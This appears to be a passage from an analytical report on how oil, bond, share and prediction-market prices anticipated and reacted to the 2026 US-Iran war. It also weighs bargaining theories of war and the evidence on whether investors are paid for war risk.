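Traders were surprised again in the summer. On 24 June 2026, a week after the memorandum, Brent closed at $74, within $2 of its pre-war price. Two weeks later the ceasefire collapsed. By mid-July Brent was at $85 and traffic through the strait had stalled, according to Al-Monitor's *Oil prices climb to $85 as US-Iran attacks intensify, Hormuz traffic stalls* (2026).

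### How expensive could oil get?

The chance of a closure that we read from prices depends on what a closure would do to the price of oil. The economist Robin Brooks has a simple way to estimate this. When supply falls, the price has to rise until buyers use less, so

price rise = share of world supply lost / price elasticity of demand

The elasticity measures how much consumption falls when the price rises by 1%. Brooks uses 0.15%, the middle of the academic estimates. At the worst point of the war, exports from the Gulf fell from 20 million barrels a day to 8 million, a loss of 12% in a world market of roughly 100 million. For consumption to fall by 12%, the price would have to rise by 80% (12/0.15). Starting from $61, oil should have cost $110.

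Brent closed between $112 and $118 in late March, so by then traders were pricing the closure about as the formula suggests. The highest price of the spring was $126, reached for less than a day on 30 April, below the $200 that many commentators had predicted. Brooks (2026), in *Requiem for $200 Oil*, argues that they underestimated how easily buyers could adapt. South Korea, for example, replaced much of its Saudi oil with oil from Canada and elsewhere.

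### Why did government bonds fall?

Investors who held government bonds as protection against a war lost money in March 2026. US government bonds had gained as the 2003 invasion of Iraq approached, but this time bond prices fell in the United States and across Europe. *Bond yields surge as Iran war stirs inflation fears* (Mealha) lists yields before the Iran war and their highs almost a month into it.

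| Yield, % a year | Two-year bonds | Ten-year bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.5 → 4.6 | 4.2 → 5.0 |
| Germany | 2.0 → 2.65 | 2.65 → 3.0 |
| France | 2.1 → 2.8 | 3.2 → 3.7 |
| Italy | 2.15 → 3.0 | 3.3 → 3.9 |
| United States | 3.35 → 4.0 | 3.9 → 4.4 |

A rise from 3.9% to 4.4% takes about 4% off the price of a ten-year bond, and the British rise took off about 6%.

The main reason was inflation. Expensive oil and gas raise prices throughout the economy, and central banks respond with higher interest rates, which lower bond prices. Before the war, central banks had looked more likely to cut rates than to raise them. Within a week, investors expected rate increases over the next year in eight of the ten main currency areas, according to a Rabobank strategist quoted by IFR. Many investors had also bought Italian and French bonds for their slightly higher yields, and they rushed to sell at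 the same time. The Italian two-year yield rose by more than 0.3 percentage points in the first week.

A brief burst of inflation explains the rise in two-year yields better than the rise in ten-year yields. A ten-year yield is roughly the average of the rates investors expect over ten years. If only the first two years had changed, Britain's ten-year yield would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points, but it rose by 0.8. The implied rate for years three to ten must therefore have risen by about 0.7 points in Britain and 0.5 in the United States. Yet in the first week of the war, a market measure of euro-area inflation five to ten years ahead hardly moved from 2%. Investors may have expected central banks to keep rates high for years, or they may have wanted a higher return for tying up money in uncertain times. Government borrowing to pay for the war is an unlikely cause, because the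 Pentagon put the war's cost at $48 billion by November, less than 0.2% of the US government's debt of more than $30 trillion.

Government bonds did eventually serve as protection. On 30 March they rose in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan because traders had begun to worry more about a slump than about inflation, according to Semafor's *Bonds rise as traders fear war will trigger economic slowdown* (2026). A safe country's bonds can gain or lose from a war depending on which of these fears is stronger, so neither a fall nor a rise in yields is a reliable sign that investors expect a war.

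*The surprising confidence of financial markets in developing countries* (Devie, 2026) tracks the dollar and euro bonds of 24 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Their average yield reached 7.53% on 27 March, close to its highest level in recent years. But their average spread widened by only 0.45 percentage points at first and soon fell below its pre-war level. Lenders wanted more interest from all borrowers, but did not think these governments had, on average, become more likely to default.

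Spreads moved differently across countries. By late April the spread of Congo, an oil exporter, had narrowed by 2.18 points, while that of Zambia, the largest oil importer in the group relative to its economy, had widened by 1.5 points. Spreads had also widened before the war, but Devie found no such movement in the bonds of somewhat richer developing countries and thinks the cause was unrelated to the war.

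### The October alarm

Oil was expensive in autumn 2026 even though most of it was reaching its buyers. US warships were escorting tankers through Hormuz, and *How the US Can Get Oil Prices Down* (Brooks, 2026) puts October's exports from the Gulf at 91% of their pre-war average. The Irish Times' *Oil wavers near five-month high as traders weigh risk of Iran threats* (2026) also describes the flow of crude from the Gulf as robust. Brent still reached $110 a barrel on 16 October and $117 a week later.

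American bombing had largely stopped in April, apart from a round of strikes in July. Traders were watching the midterm elections of 3 November because many people expected President Trump to resume the bombing after them. Trump gave mixed signals. Cabral (2026), in *Oil prices set for sharp monthly rise on Hormuz strikes*, reports an American threat to hit Iran alongside Trump's assurance that the conflict would "be wrapped up soon".

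On 31 October, Brooks wrote in *Markets on the Eve of War* (2026) that markets had that week fully priced in a return to full-scale war. He put Brent at $118. US shares, gold and silver had fallen, while the dollar had gained. Unlike in March, US government bonds had risen along with oil, and Brooks thought investors were buying the bonds because they feared a debt crisis in the euro area.

Brooks had already argued, in *What's Priced into Brent at $117?* (Brooks, 2026), that the price was too high even if war was coming. By his formula, a price 90% above January's corresponds to Gulf exports of only 6 million barrels a day, fewer than at the worst point of the spring. He thought new bombing might reduce exports to 13 million, which would justify a price 50% above January's, or about $90. The price of oil for delivery in December 2027 had not moved, so traders evidently expected any shortage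 to be brief.

His case is stronger if traders were unsure that war would come. If they gave bombing an even chance and expected oil at $95 without it, about where it traded in November, then a price of $117 means they expected $139 with it. By the formula, oil would reach $139 if the Gulf lost 19 of its 20 million barrels a day.

But the $90 estimate depends heavily on the assumed starting price and elasticity. It applies a 50% rise to a starting price of about $61. In June, Brooks had equated an 80% rise with roughly $125, which implies a starting price of $69, and a 50% rise from there gives $104. Lowering the elasticity from 0.15 to 0.10 instead also gives about $104, because the same loss of supply then raises the price by 70%. With both changes, his own scenario for a new bombing campaign would fully justify the $117 price.

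### Other reasons for expensive oil

Some of the oil price in October had little to do with forecasts of a new air campaign, because shipowners were charging more in response to attacks already happening. On 10 September an attack damaged the Saudi pipeline that carries oil to the Red Sea, bypassing Hormuz. According to Brooks (2026), in *Denouement to the Latest Oil Price Scare*, the panic was already subsiding a week later, but shipments had moved back to the strait, Iran was attacking more vessels there, and the cost of hiring a tanker had jumped. In mid-October Brooks blamed shipping costs for keeping oil expensive and valued this "fear factor" at $20 a barrel or more.

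Gulf exports had not quite recovered either. The missing 9% was about 1.8 million barrels a day, mostly Iranian oil held back by the American blockade. Under the formula, a shortfall of this size raises the price by 12%, or about $7. Countries such as China and Japan had drawn on their stockpiles in the spring, and refilling them would add to demand. But Brooks found that crude demand in China, Japan, South Korea and India had risen only to its pre-war level by September.

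The usual headline price also exaggerates how long traders expected oil to stay expensive. It is the price of the futures contract closest to delivery, which had only days to run at the end of October. When the next contract replaced it on Monday 2 November, the headline price fell to $105. Brooks (2026), in *What to Make of the Latest Fall in Oil Prices*, still considers the drop genuine. The best evidence is that the price of physical cargoes, which involves no switch between contracts, also fell by $10. The price for December 2027 fell too, so part of the fear had spread further into the future than Brooks had thought in October.

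The economist Menzie Chinn was less sure that traders were overreacting. In *Front Month Brent Futures near 2022 Peak Level*, Chinn (2026) accepts the logic of Brooks's argument but points out that the war had already brought several large surprises. Traders had underestimated the closure in February, so they had good reason to distrust forecasts based on what had happened so far, and might sensibly allow for a worse disruption than the one in the spring.

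### What followed in November and December

The Republicans lost heavily in the midterms on 3 November. The next morning Vice President Vance blamed the war in a post, and Brent fell almost 7% within an hour (Brooks, 2026, *Lessons from the Midterms*). But Brooks thought Trump might still resume the bombing to change the subject (Brooks, 2026, *Markets After the Blue Wave*).

Trump kept up the blockade instead. Brent lost 16% in the first week of November and was at $96 on the 13th, according to AsiaOne's *Oil prices set for second weekly decline* (2026), which gives rising American stocks of crude and fuel as one reason for the fall. By the end of the month it had fallen to about $91. AsiaOne's *Oil notches first weekly gain in November on supply fears* (2026) attributes the decline to relief that Trump had not stepped up military action after the elections.

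The high oil price in October reflected a risk of American bombing around the midterms. The bombing did not happen, but the price was not clearly a mistake. If oil would have cost $95 without a new campaign and $125 (the highest price Brooks thought possible) with one, the October price of $117 implied a 73% chance of bombing. If traders expected bombing to raise the price to $150, $117 implied a 40% chance, which was not unreasonable given the American threats. High oil prices may even have helped prevent the bombing that traders feared, since expensive fuel contributed to the defeat that made the war a political burden.

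The question is still open over a longer period. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that five tankers hit mines in the strait on 30 November and 1 December, and Iran's military chief threatened oil terminals across the region if anyone attacked Iran's energy infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026) gives a Brent price of $95 for 2 December. Gulf exports in November were slightly lower than in October but still more than 80% of their pre-war level. At that level of exports, Brooks's formula would justify a price of no more than about $78.

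The remaining $17 suggests that traders were still worried about a wider war, though the formula may also leave something out, such as shipping costs. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) describes investors as calm about the tension, and analysts at the bank ING doubted that prices would rise much further because they expected a growing oil surplus in 2027. But two days later, oil was heading for its largest weekly gain since October, according to The Shipping Tribune's *Oil set for strongest weekly gain since October as Hormuz tensions persist*.

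## Why do prices miss wars, and are investors paid for the risk?

Prices moved sharply when most of these wars began, so investors had been at least partly surprised. Perhaps nobody could have done better, because only a few officials knew what their governments would do. Or investors may have misjudged the information they had, or been unable to act on it. Price falls at the outbreak fit both explanations. Returns over many crises can help separate them, because investors who habitually underestimate the risk of war will earn too little on the assets it damages.

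### Why surprise might be unavoidable

War destroys things the two sides could have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why sensible governments don't settle on terms that reflect the likely result instead of fighting. Suppose two countries dispute something worth $100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each $20. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

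One obstacle is that governments have secrets and reasons to lie about them. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) extends the example by having country A make an offer without knowing what a war would cost its rival, B. B's cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50. An offer of $50 would guarantee peace, but A does best on average by offering $35. B refuses that offer if war would cost it less than $15, so the chance of war is 30%. (Gartzke says that war and peace are equally likely, but that is true only if A can fight for free.) A can't learn B's cost by asking, because B would claim that it was low whatever the truth.

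An investor who knew everything except B's secret would also put the chance of war at 30%. A fair price would then already reflect 30% of the loss that war would cause, and the other 70% of that loss would come when the invasion began.

Gartzke argues that better public information can't remove this surprise. If A learned that B was unusually willing to fight, it would offer more, and the war would not happen. The offer already reflects anything both governments can see, so whether they fight depends on information they don't share. Gartzke compares this to share prices, which already reflect public information and so move only on unexpected news. He thinks researchers may learn to predict crises, but will do little better than chance at predicting which of them end in war.

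In July 1914, diplomats struggled to tell sincere threats from bluffs. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning was sincere, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing. London's bond investors had no better way to tell the difference.

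Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders and most European observers were almost certain that Russia would win a war with Japan. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. He had much better intelligence, but Japan could not reveal how it planned to win without spoiling the plan. An investor who relied on public information would have been too confident of a Russian victory, as the tsar was.

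### Wars that were announced

Governments do not always settle the wars they can foresee. The wars with Iraq in 1991 and 2003 both followed months of threats and a final deadline, and the Iraqi government could see the same troop movements and news reports as investors. Two days before the bombing began in 1991, many oil traders thought war was inevitable. Six weeks before the 2003 invasion, bettors put the chance of Saddam Hussein's fall by June of that year at 75%.

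Fearon's second explanation for war is that governments can't trust each other to keep a bargain, even when neither has secrets. Suppose that a declining country has a 60% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20% chance next year. The prize is worth $100 in total but arrives as income of $5 a year. A war would cost the country $10, so attacking now is worth $50. If the country waits, its rival can hand over all of this year's $5, but next year the rival will be strong enough to leave it only about $9 of the remaining $95, for a total of about $14. The rival may promise more, but nobody can enforce the promise. The declining country therefore attacks, and an outsider who knew these numbers could predict it.

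Something similar arguably happened in 2003. Saddam Hussein could not prove that he would stay disarmed after the American army went home, and he had little reason to trust an American promise to leave him in power.

Gartzke thinks wars between countries that can never trust each other must be rare, because they would have to fight until one was exhausted, and that prospect should frighten them into a deal. He admits that he asserts this without proving it. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as an attempt to stop a rival from growing stronger. If Taylor was right, secrecy is a weaker excuse for investors' failure to foresee these wars, which cost them the most.

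In the winter of 2021–22 the US government published its intelligence about Russia's plans, but no bargain followed. Investors still had some reason to doubt that Russia would invade. Fearon points out that a threat is more believable when it is expensive to make, but a government may pay for a large mobilisation in the hope of winning concessions without a fight. Until 21 February, Russia's troops on the border could have been there either to invade or to win concessions. That uncertainty does not justify the rise in Moscow share prices on 22 February, after Russia had ordered troops into Ukraine.

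Leaders' hidden intentions also can't explain why prices stay steady in an obvious crisis. An investor who can't tell which of three crises will end in war should still pay less for the assets at risk in all three.

### Why investors might misjudge the odds

Investors have few wars to learn from. A country fights a full-scale war about once every 74 years and sees fighting on its own territory about once every 119, according to estimates quoted in *War Discourse and Disaster Premia*. An investor with a 30-year career therefore has about a 67% chance of never seeing their country in a full-scale war during that time. If wars were twice as frequent, the chance would still be 44%, so investors can learn little from personal experience about how likely war is.

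Ferguson blames complacency on the fading memory of past wars, but he also argues that weapons and financial rules change too much for the last war to be a reliable guide. For example, British long-term interest rates rose in the First World War but fell in the Second, partly because of government controls on the capital market.

Investors may also expect governments to think as they do. In March 2022 Euromoney's *Markets can't price this level of geopolitical risk* reported that most investors had ignored the build-up around Ukraine because a diplomatic solution made economic sense. By Fearon's logic this is a reasonable starting assumption, since some bargain would nearly always leave both sides better off than war, but it becomes a mistake if investors keep it regardless of the evidence.

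Political loyalties are harder to detect in prices, because each asset normally has a single price. Jha, Koudijs and Salgado (2024), in *Markets under Siege*, found an exception in the Franco-Prussian War. In September 1870 the Prussian army surrounded Paris and cut its telegraph lines. The stock exchanges in Paris, Lyon and Bordeaux continued to trade the same French government bond, but traders could no longer easily buy it in one city and sell it in another.

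| Period | Price in Paris compared with Lyon and Bordeaux |
|---|---|
| Whole siege, until the ceasefire in January 1871 | 0.93% higher |
| Part of the siege after the French victory at Coulmiers in November | 1.80% higher |
| From the ceasefire to the peace treaty in February | 2.59% lower |

Jha and colleagues argue that Parisians were more confident that battlefield victories would lead to better peace terms. The victory at Coulmiers encouraged them, and the ceasefire ended their hopes. Prices outside Paris rose 4.89% at the ceasefire, then fell 4.09% when Prussia's harsh terms became known, while prices in Paris moved less than 1% each time.

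Slow news is unlikely to explain the gap. Balloons and pigeons carried information throughout the siege, and the gap was largest during the peace talks, when communication was easier. Four other assets that traded both inside and outside Paris did not show the same pattern, so a shortage of cash in the city did not cause the gap either.

This is good evidence that political beliefs can affect the price of a widely held bond. But the price gaps were under 3%, even in a city under siege, and they reflected beliefs about how a war would end rather than whether one would begin. In connected markets, outsiders can trade against a local bias. A bias shared by most of the world's investors would be more serious, and this method could not detect it.

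### When a correct forecast doesn't reach prices

An investor can believe a war is likely and still not buy protection. Suppose a contract costs $1 a year and pays $30 if war breaks out that year. It makes money on average if the chance of war is above 3.3%. A fund manager who correctly puts the chance at 5% will gain an average of 50 cents a year. But there is a 77% chance of no war within five years, in which case the manager will have spent $5 and received nothing. Clients who compare the fund with a market index will see it lagging. A manager who buys no protection will lose money if war comes, but so will most competitors, and clients may find that easier to forgive.

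Protection can also fail when investors need it. If the manager sees a 30% chance that the contract won't pay in a war, because the exchange has closed or sanctions forbid the payment, the contract is worth $1.05 (0.05 × 0.7 × $30) instead of $1.50. An analyst who sees that price and assumes the contract would always pay in a war will infer a 3.5% chance of war, when the manager believes it is 5%.

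Investors' fear that they could not trade or collect during a war is realistic. Stock exchanges closed for months in 1914, and the Moscow exchange stopped share trading for a month in 2022. Euromoney reports that rouble currency swaps became almost impossible to deliver after the invasion of Ukraine, and that the largest banks had to agree on a way to shrink the contracts. Few people would expect to collect after a nuclear war. One banker told Euromoney that prices did not come close to reflecting the most extreme outcomes of the war in Ukraine.

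These obstacles discourage buyers, which should make protection too cheap. But a single war can ruin sellers, so they may charge more than the odds justify, and options that pay only in a crash do tend to be expensive. Prices could therefore either understate or exaggerate the risk of war, and the best evidence of which they do is what investors have earned.

### What would fair pay look like?

Rare-disaster theory can be used to calculate a fair reward for bearing the risk of disaster. The economist Thomas Rietz proposed it in 1988 to explain why shares earn so much more than safe assets, and Robert Barro revived it in 2006 using data on twentieth-century disasters. They argued that shareholders demand high returns because shares could collapse in a catastrophe, when people most need money.

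Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cut consumption by 29% and share prices by 40%. The average loss is 0.02 × 40%, or 0.8% a year. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth 3.94 times as much in the disaster as in normal times. Shareholders will therefore want to earn about 3.2 percentage points a year (0.02 × 40% × 3.94) more than they could on an asset that keeps its value. Of this, 0.8 points cover the average loss, and the other 2.4 are the reward for bearing the risk.

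War accounts for only part of this reward. Barro and José Ursúa identified roughly 70 economic disasters in rich countries, and Ferguson notes that about a third were related to war. If the war-related disasters were typical in size, about 0.8 of the 2.4 points would be a war-risk premium.

High returns during a long peace could mean that investors exaggerate the risk of war, or that a disaster they rightly feared hasn't happened yet (the peso problem). Researchers can still test whether investors are paid for the risk. If they are, returns should be higher after the danger of war has risen, and assets that would lose more in a war should earn more on average.

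### Shareholders seem to have been paid

*Time-varying rare disaster risk and stock returns* (Berkman, Jacobsen and Lee, 2011) tested both predictions using 447 international political crises from 1918 to 2006. The data are valuable because most crises don't become full-scale wars. A country has a crisis about once every 15 years, so if every war begins with a crisis, about one crisis in five leads to a full-scale war.

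They built an index of danger from the crises. Changes in the index had a large effect on world share prices, and shares were cheaper relative to profits and dividends when the index was high. Shares in industries more sensitive to crises also earned higher returns. So investors noticed crises and demanded payment for the risk, though this doesn't show that they demanded the right amount.

*War Discourse and Disaster Premia* estimates the extra return investors earn for bearing war risk. It measures war coverage in The New York Times using five words, such as "conflict" and "war", and others that tend to appear with them. From 1871 to 2019, US shares earned an average of 6.4% a year more than safe assets. When war coverage was one standard deviation above its average, the next month's return was 3.8 percentage points higher at an annual rate.

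This reward may be fair payment for risk or the result of excessive fear in tense times. Investors may instead be too calm in quiet times, because the same relationship implies that returns are 3.8 points lower than average when newspapers write unusually little about war. War coverage is a weak guide to returns in any particular month. Using it reduced the error of return forecasts by only 0.17% over the whole period and by 1.35% over the last 20 years.

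*War Discourse and the Cross Section of Expected Stock Returns* (Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong, 2023) compares investments and finds that those that do well when war looks more likely earn less on average, as theory predicts for anything that works as insurance. But they would also earn less if investors overpaid for them out of fear, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

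Caldara and Iacoviello's geopolitical risk index helps because it measures threats and acts separately. Its long version, based on three American newspapers, goes back to 1900. The threat index jumped during the Munich crisis of September 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, while the index of acts hardly moved. But it can mislead, as in the summer of 1963, when it rose while newspapers were debating a treaty to limit nuclear tests.

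In *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century*, Gonçalves, Melone and Ricciardi (2025) sorted US shares from 1930 to 2024 by their exposure to the threats index and to the acts index. Shares more exposed to threats earned higher returns, but shares more exposed to acts did not reliably do so. High threat levels also predicted higher share returns over the next three to five years in 16 developed countries. Caldara and Iacoviello's overall index mostly follows acts, which may explain why earlier researchers who used it found no reward for exposure.

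Professional investors appear to care about the same distinction. The threat index rises and falls with the geopolitical risk that fund managers report in surveys, and investors tend to hold slightly less of the shares most exposed to it. Gonçalves and colleagues also tested whether overreaction to threats could explain the higher returns, but found more support for the explanation that investors' fear of disaster changes over time.

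The evidence suggests that shareholders have been adequately compensated for war risk, and possibly more than adequately. But it comes mainly from the United States and other countries whose stock markets survived. Shareholders in Russia lost everything after 1917, and indexes of American returns don't include that loss. There is too little evidence to say that the usual return is adequate for shares in a country that might lose a war on its own territory.

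### Holders of safe government bonds were not

Investors often buy a strong government's bonds when they fear a war. Pflueger and Yared (2024) note in *Global Hegemony and Exorbitant Privilege* that the leading power can borrow more cheaply than other countries, and that this advantage grows when geopolitical tension rises. Investors would have reason to accept the low yields if these bonds were good insurance against war.

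Government bonds have been poor insurance against war. In *Are Government Bonds Safe in Times of War and Pandemic?*, Jiang, Lustig and colleagues (2026) calculated the returns on all tradable British government bonds since 1729 and American ones since 1790. They identified major wars by how much military spending rose, and added the COVID-19 pandemic, which also led to heavy government borrowing.

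| Years into the war | Bonds before inflation | Bonds after inflation | Bonds compared with shares | Bonds compared with housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | −1% | −4% | −4% |
| 2 | +4% | −4% | −8% | −13% |
| 3 | +3% | −9% | −17% | −21% |
| 4 | +5% | −14% | −23% | −30% |

The figures are cumulative averages, and those for housing leave out the Second World War. Including the pandemic probably makes the losses look somewhat larger than in wars alone, because British bonds lost 32% of their real value between 2019 and 2023. But losses in the world wars were also very large. From 1913 to 1920, British government bonds lost 61% of their real value and American ones lost 45%.

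Neither government defaulted on these bonds. Inflation totalled about 20% over the first four years of a typical war, and governments kept interest rates from rising to match. From 1942 the US central bank held the yield on short-term government debt at 0.375% and capped long-term bond yields at 2.5%. In the First World War the British Treasury taxed income from other securities more heavily and threatened to make investors buy government debt. Some of bondholders' losses therefore came from coercion, and wartime bond prices did not always reflect what investors believed.

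Over the long run, bondholders still made money after inflation. The study counts six major wars for Britain and eight for the United States, excluding the pandemic, or one every 49 and 29 years respectively. A 14% loss at those intervals averages only 0.3–0.5% a year. After all losses, British bonds returned an average of 2.3% a year above inflation and American bonds 2.9%.

Bondholders earned enough to cover their losses but no visible reward for the risk. Shares beat bonds by 3.0 percentage points a year in Britain and 3.5 in the United States, even though bonds did worse than shares in nearly all the wars. Under rare-disaster theory, the asset that loses most in a disaster should have the highest average return, so bonds should have beaten shares. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the usual versions of the theory can't explain this result.

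Investors may accept a low return on government bonds because the bonds protect them against disasters other than war. Two or more years after the start of a financial crisis, government bonds had gained 12% after inflation and beaten shares by 16 percentage points. But consumption falls further in major wars than in financial crises, so the wartime losses on bonds should matter more to investors.

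Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a co-author of the study, told Columbia Business School that investors were "sort of getting fooled", and guessed that they kept making the mistake because wars are infrequent and memories are short. The sample contains only about a dozen wars, and two of them dominate the losses, but the losses recur across three centuries. They are the best evidence of systematic mispricing in the record. Investors probably misjudged what a war would do to inflation and interest rates, rather than whether one would come.

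Weaker governments' bonds have paid investors better. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Josefin Meyer, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch showing that foreign-currency government bonds have earned more than British and American ones since 1815, despite frequent defaults. Buyers knew they were taking a risk and demanded a higher return for it, but that extra return also covers defaults unrelated to war.

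War risk therefore looks underpriced mainly in the assets that investors buy for safety. When war is in the news, frightened investors sell shares at prices that reward the buyer and may be too low. They put the money into bonds, which have lost more than shares in most major wars.

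## Do prediction markets, experts or statistical models forecast wars better?

Unlike bond and share prices, prediction markets give explicit odds on a strike or a ceasefire, but they have been much better at predicting whether an attack would come than when. On Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, the typical contract on a military strike cost only 32 cents on the dollar the day before the strike became public. Historical frequencies and statistical models are a starting point for estimating such odds, but they are little help in forecasting a particular week. Some of the most successful bets on military operations seem to have come from people who knew the plans.

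### How an event contract works

Each question on Polymarket has a Yes share and a No share, and the winning share pays $1. Anyone can exchange $1 for one share of each, so the two prices add up to about $1. A Yes price of 20 cents implies a 20% chance. Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, sells similar contracts. Because the payoff is fixed, the price gives q without an estimate of what a war would cost. Li and Xie (2026), in *Trade Policy Surprises and U.S. Convenience Yields*, still describe Polymarket prices as risk-neutral probabilities.

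Event contracts can also make other prices easier to interpret. The $11 rise in oil before the attack on Iran in February 2026 was consistent with many combinations of the chance of strikes and the chance that strikes would close the Strait of Hormuz. A week before the attack, Polymarket traders put the chance of an American strike by the end of the year at 75%, according to *Whether Is Not When*. With that figure and the same assumed price effects, the $11 rise implies a 21% chance that strikes would lead to a long closure, and so a 16% chance overall of strikes followed by a long closure.

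The same traders put the chance of a strike by 28 February, the day it happened, at only 20%. Polymarket listed this question with 63 deadlines in 2026. A strike by February also counts as a strike by December, so the prices for the deadlines together form a forecast of the date. *Whether Is Not When* calls such a set a deadline ladder.

Many of these markets are so small that one determined trader can move the price. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that the median political market attracted $26,521 in total, although a few popular ones raised the average to $806,346. But *Whether Is Not When* found no sign that busier contracts gave earlier warning.

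Traders also have to predict how the exchange will apply its rules. For example, a missile launch does not settle a contract on missiles entering Israeli airspace. On Polymarket, anyone can dispute a proposed outcome, and holders of a separate cryptocurrency token then vote on it. If traders are sure a limited raid will happen but think it has a 60% chance of counting as an invasion, an invasion contract that pays $1 is worth 60 cents.

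### Why a 2% chance can cost 5 cents

Exchanges normally pay no interest on money held in a long contract. Suppose the chance of a war within a year is 2% and safe deposits pay 4%. A No share will be worth 98 cents on average in a year, so a trader who could earn 4% on a deposit will pay at most 0.98/1.04, or 94.2 cents, for it today. The Yes price can therefore be as high as 5.8 cents before anyone has a reason to bet against the war. Similarly, a Yes share is worth buying only below 0.02/1.04, or 1.9 cents. Between those two prices, neither side can expect to earn more than a bank deposit would pay.

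| True chance of war | Yes prices that nobody gains by correcting, one-year contract | The same, one-month contract |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9–5.8 cents | 2.0–2.3 cents |
| 10% | 9.6–13.5 cents | 10.0–10.3 cents |
| 50% | 48.1–51.9 cents | 49.8–50.2 cents |

The range is about 4 cents wide for every one-year contract. That hardly matters for an event with a 50% chance, but it can nearly triple the price of a contract on an event with a 2% chance. If most of the eager traders want to bet that a dramatic event will happen, the price will tend towards the top of the range.

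Bettors also tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, even when interest is negligible. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective cites research on Kalshi showing that low-priced contracts paid off slightly less often than their prices implied. A price of 5 cents on a war within a year is therefore weak evidence that traders put the chance at 5%. A price of 40 cents on a strike within a month needs little correction for interest or overpayment.

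### How to score a forecast

Polymarket reported in 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before the outcome, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. But 74% of its Yes/No markets end in No, so someone who always predicted No would be right 74% of the time without warning of anything.

The Brier score is a better test. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who really believes in a 70% chance expects an average score of 0.21 from saying so. Exaggerating to 90% would raise the expected score to 0.25, so the rule rewards honest forecasts.

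*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) applies this score to the 2024 US presidential election. Four large betting markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the best model based on opinion polls scored about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But this comparison covers only one election, and Donald Trump's victory improved the score of any forecaster who had given him higher odds. One war is an equally poor test, so although Metaculus gave higher odds of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine than Insight Prediction did, this doesn't show that unpaid forecasters beat betting markets.

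### Whether and when

The best evidence on military contracts comes from *Whether Is Not When*, which uses all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket up to September 2026. The paper starts with 3,686 markets on conflicts and identifies 208 unscheduled events that happened, such as strikes, ceasefires and meetings. It dates each event by the first public report that met the contract's rules, and compares these events with 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions by central banks.

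| | Contracts at 50 cents or more, a week before | The same, a day before |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict events | 43% | 56% |
| Central-bank decisions | 98% | 100% |

Prices a day ahead varied widely by type of event. The median was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32 cents for both military strikes and ceasefires. Governments often announce talks in advance, but they have strong reasons to hide the date of an attack.

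These figures leave out the occasions when nothing happened, so a price of 32 cents before a strike does not show that traders were wrong. *Whether Is Not When* includes such occasions in a second test, based on 282 deadline ladders, which are sets of prices for the same event happening by different deadlines. On each day, the researchers used all the prices in a ladder to estimate the chance of the event within the next seven days. Of the 12,573 estimates, 494 (3.9%) were followed by the event within a week.

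| Method | Events it warned of, at a threshold of 50% | Warnings that came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contract with a deadline at least a week away | 43.5% | 24.1% | 0.062 |
| All deadlines together | 18.8% | 44.5% | 0.033 |
| Always forecasting 3.9% | 0% | – | 0.038 |

The last row is a simple benchmark calculated from the 3.9% frequency. The single contract did much worse, mainly because its deadline could be weeks away, so its price included the chance of a later attack. Using all the deadlines beat the benchmark by only about an eighth, although the benchmark relies on the overall frequency, which was known only afterwards.

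These figures also allow a rough check for mispricing. The combined prices implied a chance of at least 50% on about 210 occasions. If the prices were accurate, the event should have followed within a week at least 105 times, but it followed about 93 times. Traders may have slightly overestimated the immediate danger, but the gap is too small to be sure, because many of the 210 occasions are consecutive days in the same crisis. All the ladders together cover only 45 separate conflicts or confrontations.

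Prices contain more information about whether an event will happen than about when. The researchers measured this with the log score, which is the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 50% scores −1 bit, and 25% scores −2 bits. On whether the event would happen before the last deadline, prices beat the historical frequency by 0.25 bits per day, which brought the average score 28% closer to zero. On the date, they added only 0.04 bits, which could be due to chance because the margin of error includes zero.

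The strikes on Iran illustrate both findings, because traders were right that the United States would probably attack but badly wrong about the day. On 14 January 2026 the contract for an American strike by the end of that month reached 78 cents, but it paid nothing. By 27 February, a day before the attack, the contract for a strike by 28 February had fallen to 7 cents, while contracts with deadlines a month or more later still cost over 50 cents.

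### Base rates and statistical models

Analysts can also start from how often similar crises have led to war. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) uses a database of international crises in which leaders saw a serious threat, had little time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, 17% of these crises have become full-scale wars. About a quarter led to serious clashes, a third led to minor ones and another quarter involved no violence.

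| How the crisis began, or what was at stake | Share that led to serious clashes or full-scale war |
|---|---|
| Violence | 61% |
| Military moves without violence, such as a mobilisation | 19% |
| Words, or political or economic measures | 23% |
| Leaders saw a threat to their country's existence | 69% |
| Lower stakes | 37% |

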